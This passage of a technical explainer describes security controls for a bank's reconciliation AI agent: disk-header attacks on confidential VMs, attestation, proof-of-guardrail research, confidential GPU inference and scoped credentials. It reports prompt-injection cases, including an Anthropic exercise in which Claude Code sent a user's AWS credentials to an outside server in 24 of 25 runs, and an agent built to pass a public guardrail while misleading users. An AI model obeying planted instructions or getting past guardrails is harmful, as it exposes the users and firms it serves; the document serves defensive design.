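4. The agent writes customers' names and account numbers to the disk in plain text, and the operator reads them.

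The operator could also plant files on the disk, which the VM would accept as its own.

Trail of Bits reported the problem to the maintainers of `cryptsetup`, the Linux tool that opens these disks. They replied that LUKS was never meant to resist this kind of tampering, and that old disks still need the null cipher. LUKS2's designers intended it for disks in ordinary PCs and servers, whose owners trust the computer that opens them. `cryptsetup` 2.8.1 blocks the easiest variant of the attack, in which the disk's key is unencrypted and any password opens the disk. It still allows the null cipher for the data. An attack using that cipher requires having seen a header made with the VM's password, as whoever stores the VM's disk has.

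Seven of the eight projects had released fixes by the time of publication, and the eighth, Confidential Containers, said nobody was using the affected code in production. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054* rates the flaw in dstack at 8.5 out of 10 for severity, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356* rates the one in Edgeless Systems' Constellation at 8.3. Trail of Bits had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

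Every fix starts by copying the disk header into protected memory, so the operator cannot swap it between the check and the use. The VM can then verify a keyed hash of the header, which Trail of Bits recommends, or check each setting and reject unsafe ones. It can also add the header to the measurement, so a remote verifier can refuse a disk with the wrong cipher.

The unpatched software still produces valid reports, so Trail of Bits advises anyone who checks reports to reject the old versions. The bank therefore needs to remove old measurements from its list of expected measurements as well as add new ones. It should also ask the same question of every other unmeasured input that the operator supplies, including configuration files, network replies and the time of day.

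### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies software but does not show whether it can be trusted. Asad and colleagues point out that if the build team's own image contains a back door, the report will still contain a correct measurement of that image.

A report also describes the VM's state at launch. If an attacker later breaks in through a kernel bug, the launch measurement stays the same, and a new report with a new nonce will look as valid as the old one. A break-in before the VM requests its first report is worse, because the attacker can put their own key in the report, and the verifier would then find a correct measurement bound to the attacker's connection. The VM should therefore request its report before it reads any outside data.

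A new attestation report would not reveal an instruction planted in a remittance note, because the instruction changes no program. A hash of the language model's files could show that the bank is using the model it tested, but not how that model will treat an unusual payment. When another company hosts the model, the report from the agent's VM does not cover it, so the bank would also need reports from the provider's machines and their graphics processors.

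Sardar and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents in general. They write that a relying party also needs to know whether an agent's authority still fits the task, who is responsible for its actions and whether anyone can step in. They treat attestation as one input to answering those questions.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Some researchers have tried to get closer to proving how a model behaves by attesting the checks around it. A guardrail is a program that examines an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks those that break a rule. A customer of an online agent has to trust the developer's claim that a guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that claim without revealing the agent, whose prompts may be a trade secret.

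The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that runs in a Nitro Enclave. AWS's system measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent and passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each response, the enclave obtains a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement m and a value d = Hash(x, r), where x is the user's question and r is the response. The user calculates m from the public source code and d from the conversation, then checks both against the document. If both match, the response came from that wrapper.

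Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating by changing the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification detected every change. These tests show that the hashes and signatures work as they should, but none involved getting harmful content past the guardrail.

The enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Producing the attestation document took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took five. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. It cost more mainly because the enclave has to hold its whole system in memory. The cost difference would be smaller for a bank that already runs larger machines.

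The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard 3, which screens for harmful content, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of false statements. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can study it and write an agent that gets past it. Their example is a financial news agent that shows valid proofs while misleading its users.

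They also warn that the measurement does not cover the private agent. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so they suggest limiting the private part to prompts and other text that cannot execute. This limit would exclude an agent like the bank's if its scripts ran in the same enclave.

In the experiments, the enclave held the wrapper code that called Llama Guard, but Llama Guard itself ran on an outside service, as did the agent's main model, GPT-5.1. The attestation document shows that the wrapper sent the question to the named service and used the reply. The user still has to trust that service to have run the right model. Jin and colleagues describe accepting this further gap as a choice for the verifier.

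The method would probably work better for the bank with a simpler check. A short program could compare the supplier and account number in each proposed correction with the ledger, and it could run entirely inside the enclave. An auditor could read its source code, and each proof would show that the program had made this comparison for a particular payment.

### Attestation across several agents

The reconciliation agent may soon work with other agents. For example, it might send a request for the supplier's address to a second agent, which might call a tool server at another company. The clerk who approves the correction would then depend on three machines, possibly with three kinds of hardware.

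Most attestation covers one verifier and one environment. If the bank checks the first agent, the first agent checks the second, and the second checks the tool server, the bank still cannot conclude that the tool server is sound. The second agent may accept firmware that the bank would reject, or someone may have replaced the server between the agent's check and its use. Even if every machine is sound, the bank has no evidence that the address in the correction came from the server. Forough and colleagues write that no current TEE design supports this kind of transitive trust by itself, and that trusting the last machine in the chain depends on the claims in each report and on each agent's authority to check others.

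The reports therefore need to be linked. In one possible arrangement, each agent passes on the bank's nonce with the request. The tool server signs a report that covers the nonce, the request and its answer. The second agent's report includes a hash of the server's report and the agent's own answer, and the first agent does the same with the second agent's report. The bank can then trace the £48,200 correction back to the server's reply, check every machine against the bank's policy, and detect missing or old links.

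Existing systems supply parts of this. Birkholz and colleagues describe devices such as large routers, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and passes it on with a description of the whole device, but the parts of a router usually have one owner. In Omega, agents include an attested identity in their messages so that each can check the others before working with them. BlockA2A, another research system that Forough and colleagues survey, adds a shared ledger of each agent's actions and a way to withdraw an agent's permissions.

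Tools are a weak point because the usual protocol for connecting agents to them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a server claim any permissions. Forough and colleagues cite an analysis of 847 attack scenarios in which MCP raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23% to 41% compared with similar connections that did not use it. AttestMCP, an extension proposed in the same analysis, requires servers to prove their capabilities and authenticates their messages. Agents still have no standard way to check that an MCP server is running in a TEE.

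Mixed hardware adds work because AMD, Intel and AWS each have their own report format and certificates. Sardar objects to using a separate verifier for each, because one faulty verifier can break the whole check and each extra verifier sees potentially sensitive information about the machines. Until there is a common method for whole chains, the bank can keep its chains short and have its own verifier check every machine directly. Direct checks are possible only where the other companies agree to give the bank their reports.

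## Running the model on a protected GPU

A confidential VM keeps the operator out of the agent's memory. But the agent sends payment records to a language model, and large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Bodea and colleagues point out that if the bank attaches an ordinary GPU to a confidential VM, the hypervisor can still read the GPU's memory, including the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and the results of inference (running the model on a prompt).

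It would also find the KV cache, where the model stores intermediate calculations about all the earlier text while it writes a reply. For the returned £48,200 payment, the model would compute the cache from the supplier's name, address and account number.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose a provider runs the model in a confidential VM with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that has a confidential mode. The agent asks the model which supplier a remittance note refers to. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which the customer's software encrypts each request with keys the TEE generated, so only the TEE can decrypt it. In such a service, the prompt would take the path below. Models process text as tokens, which are numbered fragments of words and are unrelated to the ledger token.

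| Step | Where plaintext exists |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent writes the prompt and encrypts it | In the agent's confidential VM |
| 2. The prompt crosses the network and the provider's load balancer | Nowhere on the way |
| 3. The model's VM decrypts the prompt | In that VM |
| 4. The inference server converts the text into tokens | In that VM |
| 5. The GPU driver encrypts the tokens and puts them in a shared buffer | In that VM, but not in the buffer |
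| 6. The GPU fetches the tokens and decrypts them | In the GPU's protected memory |
| 7. The GPU runs the model | In the GPU's cores and protected memory, with the weights and the KV cache |
| 8. The GPU encrypts each new token and returns it through the buffer | In the GPU and the VM, but not in the buffer |
| 9. The VM converts the tokens into text and encrypts the reply | In the model's VM |
| 10. The agent decrypts the reply | In the agent's VM |

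Protecting only the GPU would leave the prompt exposed at steps 3 and 4. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) makes this point about the program that runs the inference server, which handles the plaintext on the main processor. TDXRay, a side-channel attack, targets tokenisation.

Encryption along this path does not stop the inference server from writing prompts to a log. The operator can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they go to.

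### How the H100 keeps the operator out

NVIDIA has published little about how its confidential mode works internally. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs much of the H100's design from patents, open-source driver code and experiments. In confidential mode, the GPU reserves a protected region of its memory. Once a compute engine has used that region, the hardware blocks the engine from accessing memory outside the region, so a program on the GPU cannot write the bank's data somewhere the host can read.

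A firewall keeps the host out of the protected region and away from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading the whole 16 MB register space as an attacker on the host would. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still gave a value. No public documentation explains what most of these registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to justify leaving them open.

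The GPU cannot read the VM's encrypted memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, ordinary memory that both can access and the operator can read. At start-up, the VM's driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that each message carries a tag that exposes tampering. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so a message fails to decrypt if the operator resends it.

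Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection. The driver encrypts the contents of its control commands but leaves their headers readable. An operator could use the headers to follow the GPU's activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time a transfer takes can also reveal its size.

The part that matters most for prompts is CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, which moves the user's data and the model's weights. Gu and colleagues could not inspect it because much of it is closed source, but they inferred that it encrypts the data and weights. Later evidence supports this inference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) monitored the encryption library on a newer machine while 8.25 GiB moved from the GPU to the VM, and counted decryption calls that covered 8.44 GiB.

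Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the H100 leaves it unencrypted and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes it as unencrypted on Blackwell too. The difference matters little against an administrator, because the firewall blocks access either way. Encryption would matter against someone probing the hardware, but the memory sits inside the GPU's package, and Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not claim that its GPUs resist sophisticated physical attacks.

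### Several GPUs and newer chips

The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, a multi-GPU confidential VM must take all eight GPUs in the machine, and data sent over NVLink is unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 and B300 encrypt NVLink and allow up to eight GPUs per VM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the newer Rubin design as the third generation of its confidential computing technology.

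A standard called TDISP should eventually make the bounce buffer unnecessary by letting an approved GPU access the VM's memory directly over an encrypted link. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support TDISP. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their Blackwell system.

### The GPU's own attestation report

The processor's attestation report covers the VM but not the GPU, which has a separate report. Gu and colleagues describe how a verifier program inside the confidential VM checks it:

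1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates from the GPU and its driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
3. It requests the report, which has 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings. The GPU signs the report with a key derived from its firmware measurements and a secret that NVIDIA fused into the chip.
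4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA makes the chip, supplies the expected values and reports whether anything has been revoked, so a bank that relies on attestation is trusting NVIDIA for all three.

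The bank also has to know that the GPU in one report is attached to the confidential VM in the other. Otherwise an operator could present a report from a genuine confidential VM alongside one from a genuine GPU in another machine, while sending the prompts to an unprotected GPU.

A bank that recognises the VM's measurement knows that the VM would have rejected a bad GPU, provided that the measurement covers the driver and the verifier program, and that the verifier stops the process if a check fails. The encrypted session must also end at the GPU that signed the report, or the relay attack described for network connections would work here too.

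A remote service can check both reports instead. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes one that verifies the GPU's report and the processor's measurements together before the VM receives any secrets. The article does not explain how the service establishes that both came from the same machine. A bank should ask about this, particularly because researchers have forged GPU attestation. A sensible way to link the two reports would be for the VM to include a hash of the GPU's report, together with the bank's nonce, in its own report.

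The bank should also check that its production GPUs are not in NVIDIA's development mode. This mode keeps the encryption on but re-enables the performance counters, which can reveal what a program is doing.

### What the protection costs in speed

The GPU's arithmetic runs at about its normal speed in confidential mode. The delays come from the many small commands the main processor sends to direct the GPU, each of which takes longer to send. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured 3.45 microseconds per command without protection and 15.7 with it.

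The next test ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on one B200, with eight requests at a time. Each generation step needed about 185 commands, so an extra 12 microseconds per command should add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179.

Most of that loss is avoidable. Inference software can record a sequence of commands once and have the GPU replay it in response to a single command. Normally, the main processor prepares the next step while each finished token is copied back to it, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy. Adapted software waits in a separate thread, so the main thread can prepare the next step.

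*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a Hopper GPU in a machine rented from Google Cloud. The table shows these results beside those for Blackwell. "Adapted" means the inference software included changes for confidential mode.

| Measured by | GPUs | Model | Load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
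| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion, not adapted | 64 requests at once | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, adapted | 1 to 32 at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, adapted | 32 at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, adapted | 32 at once | About 3% |
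| NVIDIA | B300s, number not stated | Qwen3.5, 397 billion, adapted | 4 to 256 at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |

The software seems to matter more than the chip, since the B200 results range from almost nothing to 39%. Verma and Drean found a similar spread in tests that included the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one B300 and the much larger Kimi K2.6 on eight. With unadapted vLLM, a popular inference program, the delay between tokens grew by about 30% under heavy load and by more than 100% under light load. Adapted software reduced the increase to about 1% in the best case. They work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference and would gain from low figures, so their high ones are fairly convincing.

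NVIDIA's own summary is generous. The article advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings reached that level.

Wang and colleagues report larger losses than the table does, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the drop in throughput by the throughput in confidential mode. Their figures measure how much extra capacity a bank must buy to do the same work. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra at first and then testing with real traffic.

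Confidential mode can add much more delay than average when a machine is nearly full. With 32 requests in progress, the 30-billion-parameter model took a median of 20.8 seconds to produce its first token in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the protected machine had reached its limit.

The loss also depends on reply length. On eight B200s with 32 requests at once, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% when MiniMax-M2.7 wrote 256 tokens per reply and 1.1% when it wrote 2,048. Reading the prompt involves heavy traffic between GPUs, and a longer reply spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. The reconciliation agent writes short proposals, so its loss on several GPUs would probably be towards the high end of this range. An overnight job can tolerate that, but a payment network that screens transactions while a customer waits has less room for delay and should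 measure the loss with its own model at its own peak load.

Protection also slows restarts. Verma and Drean measured the usual fast route from processor to GPU at 55.7 GB a second without protection and 4 to 11 GB a second with it. At those rates, loading 60 GB of weights would take about one second without protection and between 5 and 15 seconds with it.

A bank that trains a model on its own cases should expect a larger slowdown than for inference. Verma and Drean trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on eight B300s. Throughput fell 21% when they updated all the weights and 30% when they used LoRA, which uses less compute and trains only a small add-on. Asad and Grunseid found that each training step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s.

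### Three ways to host the model

With an ordinary model API, the bank sends prompts over an encrypted connection that ends at the provider's servers. Cohere, which develops and hosts language models, writes that in a typical hosted service the infrastructure provider, the company running the inference software, the model provider and the service operator could all access the data. The bank can check the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right company. Its contract can limit how long the provider keeps prompts and who may read them, and can let the bank see audit reports. But the bank has no technical way to check what happened to a particular prompt or which version of the model answered.

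Confidential inference from a provider replaces part of that trust with attestation. In Cohere's version, Model Vault Encrypted, the bank's software checks an attestation result from Intel Trust Authority before it sends anything. Neither Cohere nor the cloud operator runs this verification service. Cohere says that its own staff, the cloud provider and other tenants cannot read prompts or replies.

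Cohere lists itself among the parties the customer need not trust, but the customer does have to trust the process that builds the VM image. The code is open and the build is reproducible, so a bank can check that process itself or pay someone else to. Some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies is closed-source, and attestation can confirm only which version is running.

Not every model is available in this form. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes confidential inference as technology the company is researching to protect its model weights and its users' data.

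The bank can also run an open-weight model, whose weights anybody may download, in a confidential environment that it controls. The bank would build the VM image, record a hash of the weights and operate the verifier. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of rented confidential machines with Blackwell GPUs in every Google Cloud region that offers the non-confidential version. It describes their processor protection as AMD SEV, but Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP, so a bank should confirm which one it would get.

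| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | Who can read the weights | What the bank can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API under contract | The bank, the provider and possibly its cloud operator | The provider and possibly its cloud operator | The server's identity; for the rest, audit reports and contract terms |
| Confidential inference from a provider | The bank, if the hardware holds and the measured software is honest | The model's developer | The hardware, the firmware versions and the software image, before it sends a prompt |
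| Open-weight model in the bank's own confidential environment | The bank, including any staff who control the VM or its logs | Anyone | All of the above, plus the exact weights and the bank's own source code |

For the reconciliation agent, the open-weight model lets the bank verify the most, but the bank must also patch the inference software, tune it for confidential mode and keep enough GPUs running. That work may be worthwhile if an open model handles the bank's exceptions well enough in testing. If only a proprietary model does, confidential inference is the better choice where the provider offers it, because with the ordinary API the bank has to rely on promises it cannot test.

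A proprietary model can also run inside the bank's environment. In a reference architecture from NVIDIA, the developer delivers the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a VM and GPU that pass attestation. This keeps the weights hidden from the bank's administrators and the prompts hidden from the developer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls for the developer to verify the environment through attestation before releasing the key, and for the user to verify it too.

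The weak point of this design is the VM image, which comes from the developer and handles the bank's prompts in plaintext. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider, or against an application that logs what customers send. The bank can ask for the source code or an outside audit. It can also restrict the model VM's outbound connections to the bank's own gateway and the services needed for attestation and key release.

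## Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions

The reconciliation agent's code runs in a microVM and can read or correct the bank's ledger only by sending requests to other systems. Those systems accept or refuse each request according to the credential sent with it. If the credential allows the agent to release payments, an attacker could steal money by planting an instruction in a remittance note, however well the bank has confined the agent's code. The attacker would still need a clerk's approval to move money if the credential only allowed the agent to read records and propose changes.

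### Anthropic's phishing exercise

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt came in an email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request for help. It included routine set-up steps along with instructions to read the user's AWS credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

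Anthropic's safeguards inside the model check for a conflict between what the user wants and what the agent is doing. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so there was no conflict. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have run the same script. The exercise shows that a bank should not rely on a model to guard a secret it can read, although the 96% figure comes from a single prompt and is not a general leak rate.

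Either an egress rule that blocked the upload or a file boundary that kept the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the leak. The file boundary is stronger, because a secret that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through an attacker, a careless user or the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, requires that the language model have no access to the agent's credentials or to those its tools need.

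### From an identity to a token

Many firms identify an agent by an API key, a long random string that someone pastes into a settings file. Kasselman and colleagues advise against this. Anyone who copies the key can use it, the key does not show who is using it, and firms tend to leave it unchanged for years because replacing it is awkward.

The alternative is a workload identity, a name that the platform gives to a running program after checking it. In SPIFFE, a widely used open standard, the agent's name might be `spiffe://bank.example/payments/reconciliation`. A provisioning service checks which machine the program is on and which software image it came from, and may also request an attestation report. It then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the name to a key pair. The platform renews the certificate automatically, and the bank can repeat the checks at each renewal. AWS roles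 serve much the same purpose. AWS's *AssumeRole* lets a role's temporary credentials last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, with a default of one hour.

An identity alone does not give the agent permission to do anything. The agent presents its identity to the bank's authorization server, which applies the bank's policy and issues an access token for one named service. OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for this step. A related standard, token exchange, lets a program swap one token for another that works with a different service.

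Each service should reject tokens issued for another. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires this of MCP servers and forbids them to forward tokens they receive. Suppose the agent sends its ledger token to an outside MCP server when looking up supplier addresses. If the ledger accepts that token from anyone, whoever controls the address server could read the ledger.

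The bank can narrow a token further by action, resource, amount and time. On AWS, a program can attach a session policy when it requests a role's credentials. AWS then grants only what both documents allow:

session permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

Suppose the role can read the supplier, payroll and treasury ledgers, and the session policy allows reading and deleting in the supplier ledger. The session can then only read the supplier ledger. But a hostile program that requests its own credentials can omit the session policy and receive everything the role allows, so the platform should attach the policy. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* describes a way to do this on Kubernetes, in which an administrator sets the policy when linking a pod to a role.

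Amounts are harder to restrict, because an OAuth permission is usually a plain label such as `corrections:propose`. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for the services behind the ledger's entry point. When the entry point receives the agent's request, it swaps the access token for a transaction token, which covers a single transaction and records its amount. Someone who finds this token in a log or crash dump cannot use it to increase a £48,200 payment or start a second one. The swap happens after the agent has chosen the amount, so the bank still needs a separate limit on the amounts the agent may propose.

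### Tokens that work only with a key

Anyone with a copy of a bearer token can use it. A bound token contains a hash of a public key, and the ledger accepts the token only from a caller that proves it has the matching private key, so a thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it.

The caller can give this proof through mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. Kasselman and colleagues point out that this fails when a load balancer ends the connection and opens a new one, because the ledger then receives the load balancer's certificate instead of the agent's. The caller can instead sign each request, and the signature remains valid when the connection changes. The signed part should include the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, or an attacker could resend the request.

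Binding a token to a private key helps only if the key is harder to steal than the token. If the agent's memory holds both, a script that can read the token can also read the key.

### A proxy that adds the secret

Tracekit Box's host proxy swaps placeholders for real secrets outside the microVM. Unikraft's *Sandboxes* describes a commercial design that uses a second microVM for this. All the sandbox's traffic passes through the second microVM, which filters it and adds credentials that the sandbox never holds. A script that takes full control of the sandbox's kernel would still have to break into the second microVM to read the credentials.

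AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a reference design that keeps only some secrets out of the microVM. Anthropic hosts the model and the agent's loop, while tool calls run in a microVM in the customer's AWS account. The customer's main Anthropic key never reaches AWS's machines. But the microVM fetches a narrower "environment key" from AWS's secret store while it runs, and its role lets code inside it fetch that key. The microVM has public internet access unless the customer restricts it, so a planted script could try to fetch the environment key and send it out, as Claude did with the AWS credentials. A bank that starts from this design should restrict the microVM's outgoing traffic and preferably move the code that needs the key to another machine.

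A proxy stops a hostile script from stealing a credential but not from misusing it. While the microVM runs, the script can send any request that the proxy allows, and the proxy will add the token. The attacker is still worse off than with a stolen token, because every request has to pass the bank's rules and appears in its logs, and access ends when the platform deletes the microVM.

### Expiry and revocation

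Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, an exploratory IETF draft by an Anthropic employee, works out how long a retired agent keeps its access. The platform stops signing statements of the agent's identity, but the agent may still have a signed statement that it can trade for a token:

longest remaining access = life of the identity statement + life of the access token

The sample statement in the draft lasts five minutes. If tokens last 15 minutes and the bank retires an agent just after the platform signs a statement, the agent could keep its access for another 20 minutes.

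A bank that finds an attack in progress will want to cut off access before a token expires. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to security notices and stop accepting a token as soon as a notice arrives. The ledger could also check every token it receives with the authorization server. Revocation would then be almost immediate, but each request would take longer, and the ledger would stop working whenever the authorization server was down.

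A token's short life does little to limit how much data a thief can copy. If the ledger returns 1,000 rows a second, a thief with an unbound 15-minute token could copy 900,000 rows. The bank should also cap the number of rows each token can read.

Some systems issue a long-lived refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, considers refresh tokens important for agents that keep working after the user has left, but Carleton's draft forbids them. The ban makes sense for the overnight agent because the agent can prove its own identity every 15 minutes, so nobody has to store a long-lived secret.

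### The agent's identity and the clerk's

The easiest way to connect an agent to a ledger is to let it log in as an employee. The ledger then records everything the agent does under the employee's name, and the agent gets all of the employee's permissions, including permission to approve payments.

In the token Kasselman and colleagues describe, the `client_id` field names the agent and the `sub` field names the person or system it acts for. If a clerk asks the agent to look into a supplier during the day, the token names both, and the ledger can reject anything that either the clerk or the agent isn't allowed to do. Overnight the agent acts for nobody in particular, so both fields name the agent.

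Firms often give all their agents one shared credential. According to Carleton, this is because the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the systems it will use. Those systems then cannot distinguish one agent's actions from another's. Under the draft's proposal, the company that hosts the agents signs a statement for each one, with an identifier that it never reuses. An administrator sets up trust in the hosting company once, and new agents then need no further registration. This would save a bank a lot of work, but it would also let the hosting company vouch for agents it had made up.

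Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and expects the answer to be a mix of both. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's key store. The virtual machine receives a token with narrower permissions for each session, and revoking that token does not affect the user's access.

Approval needs the same separation, so the authorization server should ask the person directly, for instance through an app on their phone. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the agent's own interface as authorization, since the agent could misreport it. In the reconciliation example, the clerk should log in to the ledger and approve the correction there, so the approval never passes through the agent.

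### Releasing a key only to measured software

If the private key that proves the agent's identity is stored in an ordinary file, an administrator can copy it and pose as the agent. A key service can instead release the key only to software whose attestation report matches a policy.

Suppose the bank writes a small signing program, runs it in a Nitro Enclave and stores the agent's private key in encrypted form. AWS's key management service, KMS, can decrypt it. Each time the enclave starts:

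1. The enclave creates a temporary key pair. The Nitro hypervisor signs a document that contains the enclave's measurements and the temporary public key.
2. The enclave sends this document and the encrypted identity key to KMS, through the parent instance.
3. KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with the policy on its decryption key.
4. If they match, KMS decrypts the identity key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key. The parent instance carries the reply but cannot read it.

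The policy could contain this statement:

```json
{
  "Sid": "LedgerSignerOnly",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::222233334444:role/ledger-signer"
  },
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "3f9a...c07e"
    }
  }
}
```

The last value, shortened here from 96 characters, is the hash of the enclave's image. The asterisk refers only to the KMS key that carries the policy. As AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* explains, KMS refuses a request that has no valid attestation document, and AWS's activity log records the measurement from each request, so the bank can look up which version of the signing program requested the key. AWS offers similar conditions for whole rented machines that have its virtual security chip, NitroTPM.

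KMS allows a request if any policy statement permits it and none forbids it, so an attestation condition in one statement doesn't protect the key if another statement lets the same role decrypt without it. Prowler's *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, an automated check for AWS accounts, rates this mistake as high severity because a compromised parent instance could then use the key without the enclave.

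Test settings are another risk. An enclave in debug mode reports an all-zero measurement, and developers may put zeros in the policy while testing. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* warns against ever letting a debug enclave reach production secrets and recommends checking several measurements instead of one.

When a confidential VM holds a whole Kubernetes node, the launch measurement covers the node but not the containers that start on it later. Confidential AI found that two pods on the same node therefore present the same attestation. If the key service checked only the launch measurement, any pod on that node could fetch any other pod's secrets. The company's software had to give each workload its own identity, and could not take that identity from the Kubernetes control plane, which its design treats as hostile. In the bank's case, an enclave that contains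 only the signing program avoids the problem.

### The reconciliation agent's permissions in full

For the returned £48,200 payment, the pieces fit together as follows:

1. The enclave starts and gets the agent's identity key from KMS.
2. It signs a five-minute statement of the agent's identity and sends it to the bank's authorization server.
3. The server returns a 15-minute access token, which stays in the enclave.
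4. The agent asks for the invoice and the supplier's earlier payments. A proxy outside the microVM checks the request and passes it to the enclave, which adds the token and signs the request.
5. The ledger returns the rows, and the agent's script compares them with the bank statement.
6. The agent files a proposed correction by the same route, and the ledger marks it as pending.
7. In the morning, a clerk logs in to the ledger and approves or rejects it. By then the agent's token has expired.

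The token would contain:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` and `sub` | `spiffe://bank.example/payments/reconciliation` | The agent acts under its own name |
| `aud` | The supplier ledger's address | Other systems refuse the token |
| `scope` | `ledger:read` and `corrections:propose` | The agent can read and propose, but not approve |
| `authorization_details` | At most 10,000 rows, and proposals up to £50,000 | The ledger refuses larger requests |
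| `exp` | 15 minutes after issue | The ledger refuses the token after that |
| `cnf` | A hash of the enclave's public key | A copy fails without the private key |

The token should not include permission to approve, but somebody may add it later by mistake, so the ledger should also refuse an approval from any identity that belongs to an agent.

The next table shows what an attacker would gain by stealing each item.

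| Stolen item | What the attacker can do with it | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| The placeholder in the microVM | Nothing from outside; a script inside can send whatever the proxy allows | The platform deletes the microVM |
| The 15-minute token | Nothing without the enclave's key; if the bank had not bound it, read 10,000 rows and file false proposals | Expiry |
| The encrypted identity key | Nothing, unless KMS agrees to decrypt it | No action needed |
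| The parent instance's role credentials | Ask KMS to decrypt the identity key, and get a refusal if every statement has the condition | Expiry, within 12 hours at most |
| The decrypted identity key | Pose as the agent and get new tokens repeatedly | The bank disables the identity and replaces the key |
| The right to edit the KMS policy | Approve the measurement of a malicious enclave and so obtain the identity key | The bank restores the policy and replaces the key |
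| A clerk's login | Approve false corrections and so move money | The bank disables the login |

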